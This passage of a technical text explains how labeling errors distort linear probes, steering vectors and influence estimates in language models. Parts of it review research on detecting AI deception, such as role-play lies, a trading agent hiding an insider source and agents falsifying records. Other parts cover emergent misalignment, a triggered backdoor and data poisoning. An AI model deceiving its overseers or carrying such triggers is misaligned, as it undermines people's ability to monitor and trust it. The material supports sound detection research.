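Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a direction that behaves like truth. The method presents each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes

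$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if the probe is confident.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions with more than ten words, and the reverse for all others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested this too.

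They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes had learned to distinguish the two words. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.)

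Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, because the added words had no connection to the labels. Labels help rule out irrelevant features only if those features vary independently of the labels. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that when the question is what a model knows, human labels record what people know. A model can also represent what other people believe, so a probe may find a character's belief instead of the model's own.

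### Is a model deceiving when it lies on instruction?

The same difficulty affects labels for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff qualifies, but a dog's whining at the door may not, because the dog could have learned, without any idea of what its owner believes, that whining gets it into the garden. Likewise, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be giving a learned response.

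Many test cases rely on role-play. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security incident from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, as in a novel. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the scene as real. If it didn't, it wasn't deceiving anyone. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in actual use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real developers, but the question may have lowered the ratings by hinting that the prompts were artificial.

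A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is an honest answer.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. A researcher could label a statement deceptive whenever the model internally represents it as false, but would still have to decide whether fiction counts. The researcher could instead base labels on the model's written reasoning, but would then label deception as honest whenever that reasoning doesn't mention it. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can check this without clear examples of it.

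Later work has not removed this doubt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds mostly positive evidence of strategic deception. But most of the studies it reviews explicitly prompted or strongly guided the models, and none adequately separates strategic reasoning from learned chat patterns.

One response is to vary how much the prompt reveals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) first gives a model only the role of an automated trader. The second version adds the goal of protecting its gains and a warning that it will forfeit them if its report names a non-public source. The third also states the tactic. If the model uses the tactic in the third version, we know it came from the prompt. In the second, the model could have inferred the tactic from the goal and the warning, but the paper doesn't establish whether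 it did.

Another response is to label only behavior. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game for several AI agents, one agent knows which room is deadly. Proposing that a particular agent go there counts as a deceptive act, even if a warning comes before or after. Annotators can apply such a rule without guessing what an agent believes, but the label then describes what the agent did, which may not match what it intended.

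High probe scores can't establish intent either. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what Gemini had done. They can show that falsification is detectable in another model's activations, but not what Gemini intended. As with the typos, the AUROC also didn't reflect a practical weakness. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

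### Two role-plays among ten deceptive examples

Suppose a researcher has ten ordinary honest answers and ten "deceptive" ones, two of which are really role-play. Let $\Delta$ be the shift from honest answers to real deception. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the shift that comes with role-play, and assume that it is perpendicular to $\Delta$ and three times as long. If a lie in role-play involves no deception as far as the model is concerned, the difference of means is on average

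$$0.8\,\Delta + 0.2\,\mathbf{u} ,$$

which is 37° away from $\Delta$. If the model represents lies in role-play as deception too, the vector is $\Delta + 0.2\,\mathbf{u}$, which is 31° away.

The next table shows both cases, and what happens if two of the ten honest answers are also role-play. Scores are relative to an ordinary honest answer, in units of $|\Delta|^2$.

| Model treats role-play lies as deception? | Role-plays among the honest answers | Angle to Δ | Real deception | Lie in role-play | Honest role-play |
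|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 37° | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Yes | 0 | 31° | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| No | 2 | 0° | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 2 | 0° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, even an honest character in a story scores higher than a real deceiver. Any threshold low enough to catch typical deception will also flag typical fiction. Balancing the groups removes the role-play component in both cases, so the researcher doesn't need to decide first whether role-play counts as deception.

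Random error would make the problem hard to notice. With $R=32$ and ten examples per class, a clean vector is already about 61° from the true direction. The two role-plays increase the angle to 67°, and deleting them reduces it to 62°.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses a balanced design of this kind. It contrasts deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, with honest ones, such as a fact checker. Both sides involve role-play, so its effect should largely cancel. The remaining difference may not match strategic deception outside role-play, however. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examines this by training probes on lies that models tell when instructed and on lies that they tell spontaneously, then testing each probe on the other kind of lie. It also finds that a direction that works for detecting deception may not work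 for steering.

Deception may not be a single concept. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses separate pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, exaggeration and partial truth. A set of ten examples can't cover all 16, so the choice of examples partly determines which kind of deception the direction represents.

### Steering pairs that point in different directions

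When one label covers several behaviors, a steering vector averaged from the example pairs can steer some inputs the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets with two chat models. On several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. The answer format explained part of this. Some behaviors were easier to steer when the matching answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though the training data contained equal numbers of both. Tan and colleagues suggest that what people treat as one behavior may sometimes be several in the model.

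Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of test inputs in the wrong direction across 36 datasets, ranging from 3% to 50%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the thesis that extends this work, links unreliable steering to the scattered pair differences described earlier. It concludes that when the differences are scattered, a single straight direction approximates the behavior poorly.

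Correct labels can produce backward steering. Suppose three quarters of the pairs point along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and the rest, from a second kind of input, point along $\mathbf{v}_2$, which is equally long and has a cosine of −0.5 with $\mathbf{v}_1$. The average, $0.75\,\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.25\,\mathbf{v}_2$, has 62.5% of the full strength along $\mathbf{v}_1$ but −12.5% along $\mathbf{v}_2$, so it weakens the behavior in the second kind of input. It strengthens the behavior there if the second kind makes up more than a third of the pairs, which happens in about 19% of random sets of 16 drawn from the same mix. Two researchers with equally good labels could therefore get opposite results on the same input.

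The prompt format also affects the vector. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Even with the same training questions, the cosine similarities between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. With only 5 to 30 examples, any differences between formats were indistinguishable from noise. Adding examples stabilizes the average without making the pairs agree, and the vectors that moved a third of the inputs the wrong way were each built from 250 examples.

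## How can the influence of a single labeled example be measured?

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it or flip its label, refit the probe and see what changes. With a few dozen examples, this takes seconds. Influence functions estimate the change without refitting, which is useful for large datasets and whole language models. But if a probe fits a small set almost perfectly, they can greatly underestimate the effect of removing an example and greatly overestimate the effect of flipping its label.

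### Leaving one example out

*Leave-one-out retraining* fits the probe once on all the examples, then again with each example left out in turn. For 32 requests, that makes 33 fits. Comparing the full fit with the fit that omits a request shows how much that request changed the probe's weights or its score for a new request.

For a difference of means, a formula gives the exact answer. Take $n$ harmful requests with average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and $n$ harmless ones with average $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$. Removing the harmful request $\mathbf{x}_i$ and relabeling it as harmless shift the concept direction by, respectively,

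$$-\frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{h}}}{n-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{h}}}{n-1}-\frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{b}}}{n+1}.$$

Leaving examples out can also expose random labeling errors, because a probe can't memorize the label of a request it never saw. In the earlier case with $R=32$, two of the 16 requests labeled harmful are harmless. If these errors are random, a difference of means computed without one of the two requests almost always puts that request on the harmless side. If both requests are "kill" questions, the one still in the set usually leads the probe to score the missing one as harmful, which matches its wrong label and hides the error.

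### Estimating the change without refitting

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, notably Frank Hampel in 1974. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Let $L(z,\mathbf{w})$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $F(\mathbf{w})$ be the average loss over all $n$ examples plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$. At the fitted weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, the gradient of $F$ is zero. Now give example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights move by some $\boldsymbol\delta$, and at the new optimum

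$$\nabla F(\hat{\mathbf{w}}+\boldsymbol\delta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat{\mathbf{w}}+\boldsymbol\delta)=0 .$$

For a small move, the first term is about $H\boldsymbol\delta$. The matrix $H$, called the *Hessian*, holds the second derivatives of $F$ and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dropping products of small quantities leaves

$$\boldsymbol\delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat{\mathbf{w}}) .$$

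Removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Flipping its label removes the loss for the old label and adds the loss for the new one, each with weight $1/n$.

For logistic regression, let $p_i$ be the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful" for request $i$. To keep the formulas short, suppose the probe has no constant $c$. The gradient is $-(1-p_i)\mathbf{x}_i$ if the label is "harmful" and $p_i\mathbf{x}_i$ if it is "harmless". These differ by exactly $\mathbf{x}_i$, so flipping the label from harmful to harmless shifts the weights by

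$$\boldsymbol\delta_{\text{flip}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^\top+\lambda I .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the request's activation vector, $1/n$ is its share of the data and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is flat. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25 when the probe gives a request a probability of 0.5, and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. Removing the request instead gives the same shift multiplied by $1-p_i$.

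The minus sign makes sense because relabeling a request as harmless should lower its score. (At one point, Koh and Liang print the relabeling formula with the opposite sign, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.)

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is +1 if the request contains "kill" and −1 if it doesn't. The training set has one correctly labeled request for each of the four combinations. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best weights are (1.63, 0), so "kill" has no effect on the probe's output. The probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.84, so $p_j(1-p_j)=0.1367$. The average of $\mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^\top$ is $I$, so $H=0.2367\,I$.

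Now flip the label of the harmful "kill" request, (1, 1). The predicted shift is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{0.2367}\,(1,1)\approx(-1.06,\,-1.06),$$

giving new weights of about (0.58, −1.06). Refitting gives (0.82, −0.82). The estimate has the right direction but is 29% too long. After the flip, the probe treats the absence of "kill" as just as strong a sign of harm as harmfulness itself.

### Why small sets are delicate

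The error in the estimate depends heavily on the penalty. Repeating the same flip with other values of $\lambda$ gives:

| λ | Weights before the flip | Predicted shift of each weight | Actual shift of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | (1.63, 0) | −1.06 | −0.82 |
| 0.01 | (3.36, 0) | −5.89 | −1.68 |
| 0.001 | (5.25, 0) | −40.2 | −2.62 |

With a weak penalty, the probe fits its examples very confidently, so $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero and $H$ shrinks toward $\lambda I$. In the last row, $H is only about six times $\lambda I$. The predicted shift therefore grows almost as fast as $1/\lambda$. The actual shift grows much more slowly, because the flipped label makes the probe less confident, which increases the curvature of the loss again. The formula doesn't account for this change because it keeps $H$ fixed.

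A small safety set has the same problem in many more dimensions. With 32 requests and 3,584 dimensions, the training data has no component along at least 3,552 orthogonal directions, and the curvature along those directions is exactly $\lambda$.

For removals, the estimate is usually too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, explain that removing an example also removes its contribution to $H$, which lets the weights move further. They correct for this by dividing the estimated shift by $1-h_i$, where

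$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i$$

is the example's *leverage*, the share of the curvature along $\mathbf{x}_i$ that the example itself supplies. They tested the correction with logistic regression on fixed features of images, emails and sounds. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, while the corrected estimates were close to the results of refitting. The gap widened as they reduced the number of examples relative to dimensions, and a strong penalty closed it. In another test, they added mislabeled pictures to the training data, such as a car labeled "truck". Ordinary influence functions again tended to underestimate the effect of removing them.

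Both errors appear in the extreme case where all training examples are perpendicular to each other, as the random parts of activations nearly are, and the probe gives each one a score of 4 on the correct side (98% confidence). Removing an example lowers its score from 4 to 0, but the influence function predicts a drop of only 0.8. The leverage correction predicts a drop of exactly 4. Flipping the example's label moves its score from 4 to −4, a drop of 8, but the flip formula predicts a drop of 45.

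A related problem arises with support vector machines, whose loss consists of straight pieces with no curvature. Koh and Liang found that influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing training examples from these models. When they computed the estimates with a slightly smoothed loss, the correlation with the effects measured by actual retraining rose to 0.95.

For a few dozen examples, refitting is simpler. Koh and Liang note that early work on influence mostly used small datasets, such as one with 24 examples and 10 features, and emphasized exact solutions.

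### When a few examples decide a conclusion

A conclusion may depend on several examples together even if no single one is decisive. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, search for the smallest group whose removal would reverse a result. Let $\phi$ be the quantity that supports the conclusion, such as the gap between the average scores of deceptive and honest answers, and let $\psi_i$ be its derivative with respect to the weight of example $i$. The predicted change from dropping a group $S$ is

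$$-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i .$$

If the conclusion is that $\phi$ is positive, the researcher drops examples in decreasing order of $\psi_i$ until the predicted $\phi$ is negative, then refits once without them. If the refit also reverses the conclusion, then the conclusion definitely depends on those examples, even if the approximation was inaccurate. If it doesn't, removing some other group might still reverse the conclusion.

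The method showed that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn several results in published economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10%. Broderick and colleagues show that results are this sensitive when the signal is weak relative to the noise. Standard errors don't reveal the sensitivity, and it doesn't disappear in large samples.

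Human preference data can be just as sensitive. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. Dropping two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. The ranking uses a form of logistic regression that developers also use to train models on human preferences. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

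Even in a large dataset, a model's predictions about a small subgroup can depend on a few examples. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They kept only four of the 24 young children in the training data, three who had returned and one who hadn't. The model wrongly classified many children in the test set. Using influence functions, Koh and Liang traced one of these errors to the four training children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

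Koh and Liang also showed that an attacker can flip predictions without changing any labels. They trained a linear classifier, in effect a probe, on top of a fixed image network, using 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For 57% of the 591 test pictures that the classifier got right, an invisible change to one training picture flipped the prediction. Changing two training pictures raised this to 77%. Ambiguous pictures, such as one that showed both a dog and a fish, were effective targets because the classifier was unsure about them.

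With 32 examples, a researcher can skip the approximation and refit without each possible group of one to four examples. There are 41,448 such groups, so if each fit takes a hundredth of a second, all of them take about seven minutes. Broderick and colleagues calculate that trying every group of four from 400 observations, at one second each, would take more than 33 years.

### Influence in whole networks

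When the labels are used to train the model itself, retraining it for each example usually takes too much compute. Influence functions are also less reliable in this case, because a neural network's loss can have many minima.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the effects of actual retraining. For a tiny network trained to tell iris species apart, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with a penalty on the weights and 0.51 without one. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. On the large image dataset ImageNet, even retraining with one example left out gave noisy results.

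Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions better approximate the effect of a more limited change than retraining without an example. In this change, the trained network is adjusted to raise its loss on that example while its parameters and other predictions stay nearly the same. Retraining from scratch can lead a network to a different solution for reasons unrelated to the missing example. If the original training stopped early, further training also changes the network in unrelated ways. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates' correlation with full retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the more limited change ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

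An answer to the more limited question may be enough to find suspicious labels, but it is weaker evidence for a claim such as "without this example, the model would have refused".

Size is another obstacle. For a model with seven billion parameters, $H$ has 49 quintillion entries. Zhu and Cangelosi review several ways around this:

- LiSSA approximates the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient step by step, from small batches of data. It often needs thousands of steps.
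- EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of $H$ from two much smaller matrices.
- DataInf uses a closed formula for fine-tuning methods that train only small add-on matrices.
- TRAK estimates influence from a small number of saved copies of the model.
- SOURCE also takes into account the steps by which training reached the final parameters.

Zhu and Cangelosi also tested how well influence scores predict the outputs of image models retrained on random halves of the data. The average rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.50 on four datasets.

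### Finding biased labels in human feedback

Leave-one-out tests can miss an error that several examples share, because removing one example leaves the others to produce the same effect. One remedy is to measure how each example affects the model's performance on a separate set of trusted labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers.

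Researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In one training set, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. They then estimated how each training pair affected the loss on trusted pairs, in which the preferred answer was helpful and either short or free of flattery.

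The influence scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, such as distance to trusted examples, reached about 0.6. At equal false-alarm rates, influence scores also detected more flipped pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to judge the answers.

An AUROC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when errors are rare. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the 984 pairs flipped for length also flags about 1,600 unflipped ones.

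Min and colleagues also searched the original data for human labeling errors. They asked human reviewers to check the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs. The reviewers judged 47 of the most harmful pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of the random pairs.

As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the biases accurately, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

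A few errors among the trusted labels could cancel the signal from many correct ones. Suppose the reward model gives the better answer in each trusted pair a probability of 80%. A correct label then contributes to the gradient with a weight of 0.2, and a wrong one contributes in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.8. If 10 of 50 trusted labels are wrong at random, the 40 correct ones contribute $40\times0.2=8$ and the wrong ones $10\times0.8=8$, so on average the signal disappears.

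### Measuring influence on a concept

Influence functions usually measure how a training example affects a particular output, and the examples they find often resemble that output in wording more than in meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a training example affects a concept direction $\mathbf{v}$.

Let $\mathbf{a}(x)$ be the activations for text $x$ at one layer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Instead of the loss on a test answer, the method looks at $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(x_{\text{test}})$, the strength of the concept in a test text. Written so that a positive score means that training example $z$ strengthens the concept, the influence is

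$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z)=-\nabla_\theta\!\left(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(x_{\text{test}})\right)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)
=-\mathbf{v}^\top J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}J_{\text{train}}^\top\,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}L(z).$$

The second form follows from the chain rule. The matrices $J$ record how the activations for the test and training texts change with each parameter.

Three simplifications make the method much faster:

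1. Replace $H$ and then $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity matrix. This leaves $-\mathbf{v}^\top\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}L(z)$, the extent to which the example's gradient pushes activations along the concept.
2. Approximate that push by the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is called the *projection difference*.
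3. Leave out the model's own answer. The remaining score, $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(z)$, is called the *vector filter*, and it is the same dot product that a probe computes.

On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, ordinary influence functions 1,161, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as ordinary influence functions. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions don't include preparing $H$.

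Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in other areas too. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. For each method, they ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" direction from earlier work, removed those with the highest scores and retrained Qwen2.5 7B. Another language model rated how evil the retrained model's answers were.

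Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the rating for every dataset, and Concept Influence worked best. The fast methods did well on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On the math data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The activations for a wrong sum may not show evil, even if training on many wrong sums changes the model's behavior. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on two of the datasets.

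The vector filter did best on ordinary training data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised Qwen2 7B's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil rating of 0.8.

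### When the concept direction comes from bad labels

Kowal and colleagues did not test directions built from wrong labels, but the formula shows how an error would carry over. The score is proportional to $\mathbf{v}$, so any unwanted part of the direction adds its own influence. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the requests labeled harmful are really harmless "kill" questions, the earlier direction $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon\mathbf{u}$ gives

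$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z)=(1-\varepsilon)\,I_\Delta(z)+\varepsilon\,I_{\mathbf{u}}(z).$$

In the earlier example, a 10% share was enough for an average harmless "kill" question to score as high as an average harmful request. A vector filter using this direction would remove both from the training data, so two bad labels in a small set could lead to the removal of thousands of harmless examples. The model would then see few harmless uses of "kill" and might become too cautious about them.

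Random labeling errors make the ranking less precise. If the influences of training examples scatter equally in all directions, the correlation between the estimated and correct scores equals the cosine between the estimated and correct directions. With $R=32$, 16 examples per class and 20% wrong labels, this correlation is 0.39. If the scores are also normally distributed, removing the top tenth would catch about 26% of the examples that belong there, compared with 37% if all the labels were correct and 10% if the examples were removed at random.

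Influence can also be measured along a direction that doesn't depend on such labels. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to give hostile answers whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the features of sparse autoencoder-like networks before and after this training and picked out the new ones, without using knowledge of the trigger. Measuring each training example's influence on these features identified the examples responsible for the hostile answers, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

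If the direction comes from a few labels, a researcher can leave out one label at a time, recompute the direction, and rank the training data again. With the vector filter and stored activations, the new ranking takes only one dot product per training example for each new direction. If the list of examples to remove changes a lot when one label is missing, the filter depends too heavily on that label.

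## How can a small labeled set be checked and repaired?

A researcher can split a small set in half, compute a direction from each half and compare the two, then reread every example whose label differs from the prediction of a probe trained without it. Both checks find random errors more easily than errors with a shared cause. Collecting more labels for each example also removes mainly random errors. If the direction is a difference of means, the same budget is better spent on new examples unless they are expensive. Language models can relabel data cheaply, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. The best protection against errors with a shared cause is to write the examples in pairs that differ only in what decides the label.

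### Splitting the set in half

The first check needs no new labels. The researcher randomly divides the 32 requests into two groups, each with eight harmful and eight harmless requests, computes a difference of means for each group, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine from a single split depends partly on chance, so it is better to average it over about a hundred splits.

Each half is noisier than the full set, so this average, $c$, understates how good the full vector is. Under the assumptions of the earlier cosine formula, the full vector's cosine with the direction that unlimited data from the same annotators would give is about

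$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}} .$$

With $R=32$ and correct labels, the halves have a cosine of 0.20, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.58 for the full set. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, these values fall to 0.08 and 0.39. A low value shows that the direction is noisy, but not whether the cause is wrong labels or too few examples.

The halves must also be independent, so requests that come from one template belong in the same half. Wu and Wei followed this rule when they separated training data from test data. In their set of true and false statements, for instance, the statements about who is married to whom are either all in the training data or all in the test data.

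The researcher should also compare the two probes' decisions on new requests, which can be unlabeled. In the $R=32$ example with equal scatter, two probes with a cosine of 0.20 still agree on more than 99% of new requests. This agreement may be enough for a monitor, but not for a steering vector.

A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong concept. Suppose each class has 1,000 requests, and an eighth of those labeled harmful are harmless "kill" questions. The directions computed from the two halves of the set then have a cosine of about 0.93, from which one would estimate that the full vector is about 11° off. It is actually 25° away from harmfulness, because both halves contain the same error. The same would happen with the ChatGPT texts that tend to end in a period, even though every label there is correct.

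### Labels that a probe confidently contradicts

The next step is to look for individual examples that may be mislabeled. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. The method first divides the data into parts, four in most of the paper's experiments, and trains a classifier on all parts but one. The classifier then estimates the probability of every class for each example in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label.

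Held-out predictions are essential because a probe can memorize the label of any request it has seen.

The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples labeled with it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\text{label}=j} p_i(j).$$

An example is suspect if the classifier's probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. The threshold is the average probability of the class among examples labeled with it. Suppose requests labeled harmful average 0.80 for "harmful", and requests labeled harmless average 0.65 for "harmless". A request labeled harmful is then suspect if its probability of being harmless is at least 0.65, while one labeled harmless is suspect only if its probability of being harmful is at least 0.80. Using separate thresholds compensates for a classifier that is overconfident about one class.

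Northcutt and colleagues tested several versions of the method on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% of the labels wrong. Between 64% and 82% of the flagged pictures were mislabeled, and the methods found 78% to 96% of the errors. Removing the flagged pictures before training raised test accuracy from about 78% to 91% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and from 60% to 87% when 40% were wrong.

Real errors are harder to identify. People checked 500 random pictures that the method had flagged in ImageNet and found a problem with 58% of them, such as a wrong label, two objects in one picture or two overlapping classes. In a test on a million Amazon reviews, the method removed about 250,000, although Northcutt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 4% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy still rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but a set of 32 is too small to lose a quarter of its examples. The classifier also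 missed the sarcasm in a one-star review, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", and flagged it as probably positive.

In a small set, a flag is best treated as a reason to reread an example. Suppose 3 of 32 labels are wrong and the held-out probe classifies 85% of requests correctly. It will contradict about seven labels, of which two or three are real errors. Deleting all seven would cost four or five good examples, while rereading them takes a few minutes. (Rereading all 32 doesn't take much longer, preferably with the original labels hidden.)

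Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class and not on its content. An annotator who marks every "kill" question as harmful breaks this assumption. The held-out predictions then tend to agree with the wrong labels, as in leave-one-out tests. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, in experiments on CIFAR-10, the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that humans recognized.

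Labeling errors shared by the training and validation sets can also lead a researcher who trusts the validation score to pick the worse probe. If an eighth of the validation requests labeled harmful are actually harmless "kill" questions, a probe that perfectly detects harmfulness has an AUROC of only about 0.94 on those labels, while a probe that has learned the annotator's rule can score 1. To prevent this, someone who did not label the training set should label at least part of the validation set, working from the written definition.

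### Errors in a grammar dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues found suspicious labels by accident in CoLA, the collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. They were looking at a single sparse autoencoder feature that responds to ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76 on the dataset's labels. Many sentences that activated the feature but were labeled "grammatical" were actually ungrammatical. The same kind of error could also be found with ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations.

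To estimate how common such errors were, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. A majority of the three models disagreed with 25% of the labels, while native speakers had disagreed with 13% in the earlier check. If the two samples are comparable, native speakers would have agreed with at most about half of the models' corrections. The 25% therefore measures disagreement with the labels, and the true error rate could be much lower.

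The team then treated the models' majority label as correct and tested three classifiers trained on the original labels: the single feature, a probe using 128 features, and logistic regression. All three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences where the majority label differed from the original, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst.

This doesn't show that the single feature captured grammar better. There are only two labels, so a classifier is right on these mislabeled sentences whenever its answer differs from the original label. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single feature must have lost on the other sentences roughly what it gained on these. A classifier that fits the original labels less closely will look good on this test even if some of its disagreements are mistakes. The disagreements were useful because the researchers could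 use them to choose which sentences to read.

### More labels or more examples?

Once a researcher suspects random errors, the obvious repair is to collect more votes. If three annotators each err independently with probability $\varepsilon$, their majority is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon^3+3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon).$$

When each vote has an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.2$, the majority of three independent votes has an error rate of 0.104, about half as high. But the same money would buy single labels for three times as many requests. For a difference of means, a single label adds $(1-0.4)^2=0.36$ to the effective sample size, while three votes on one request add $(1-0.208)^2=0.63$, or only 0.21 per label.

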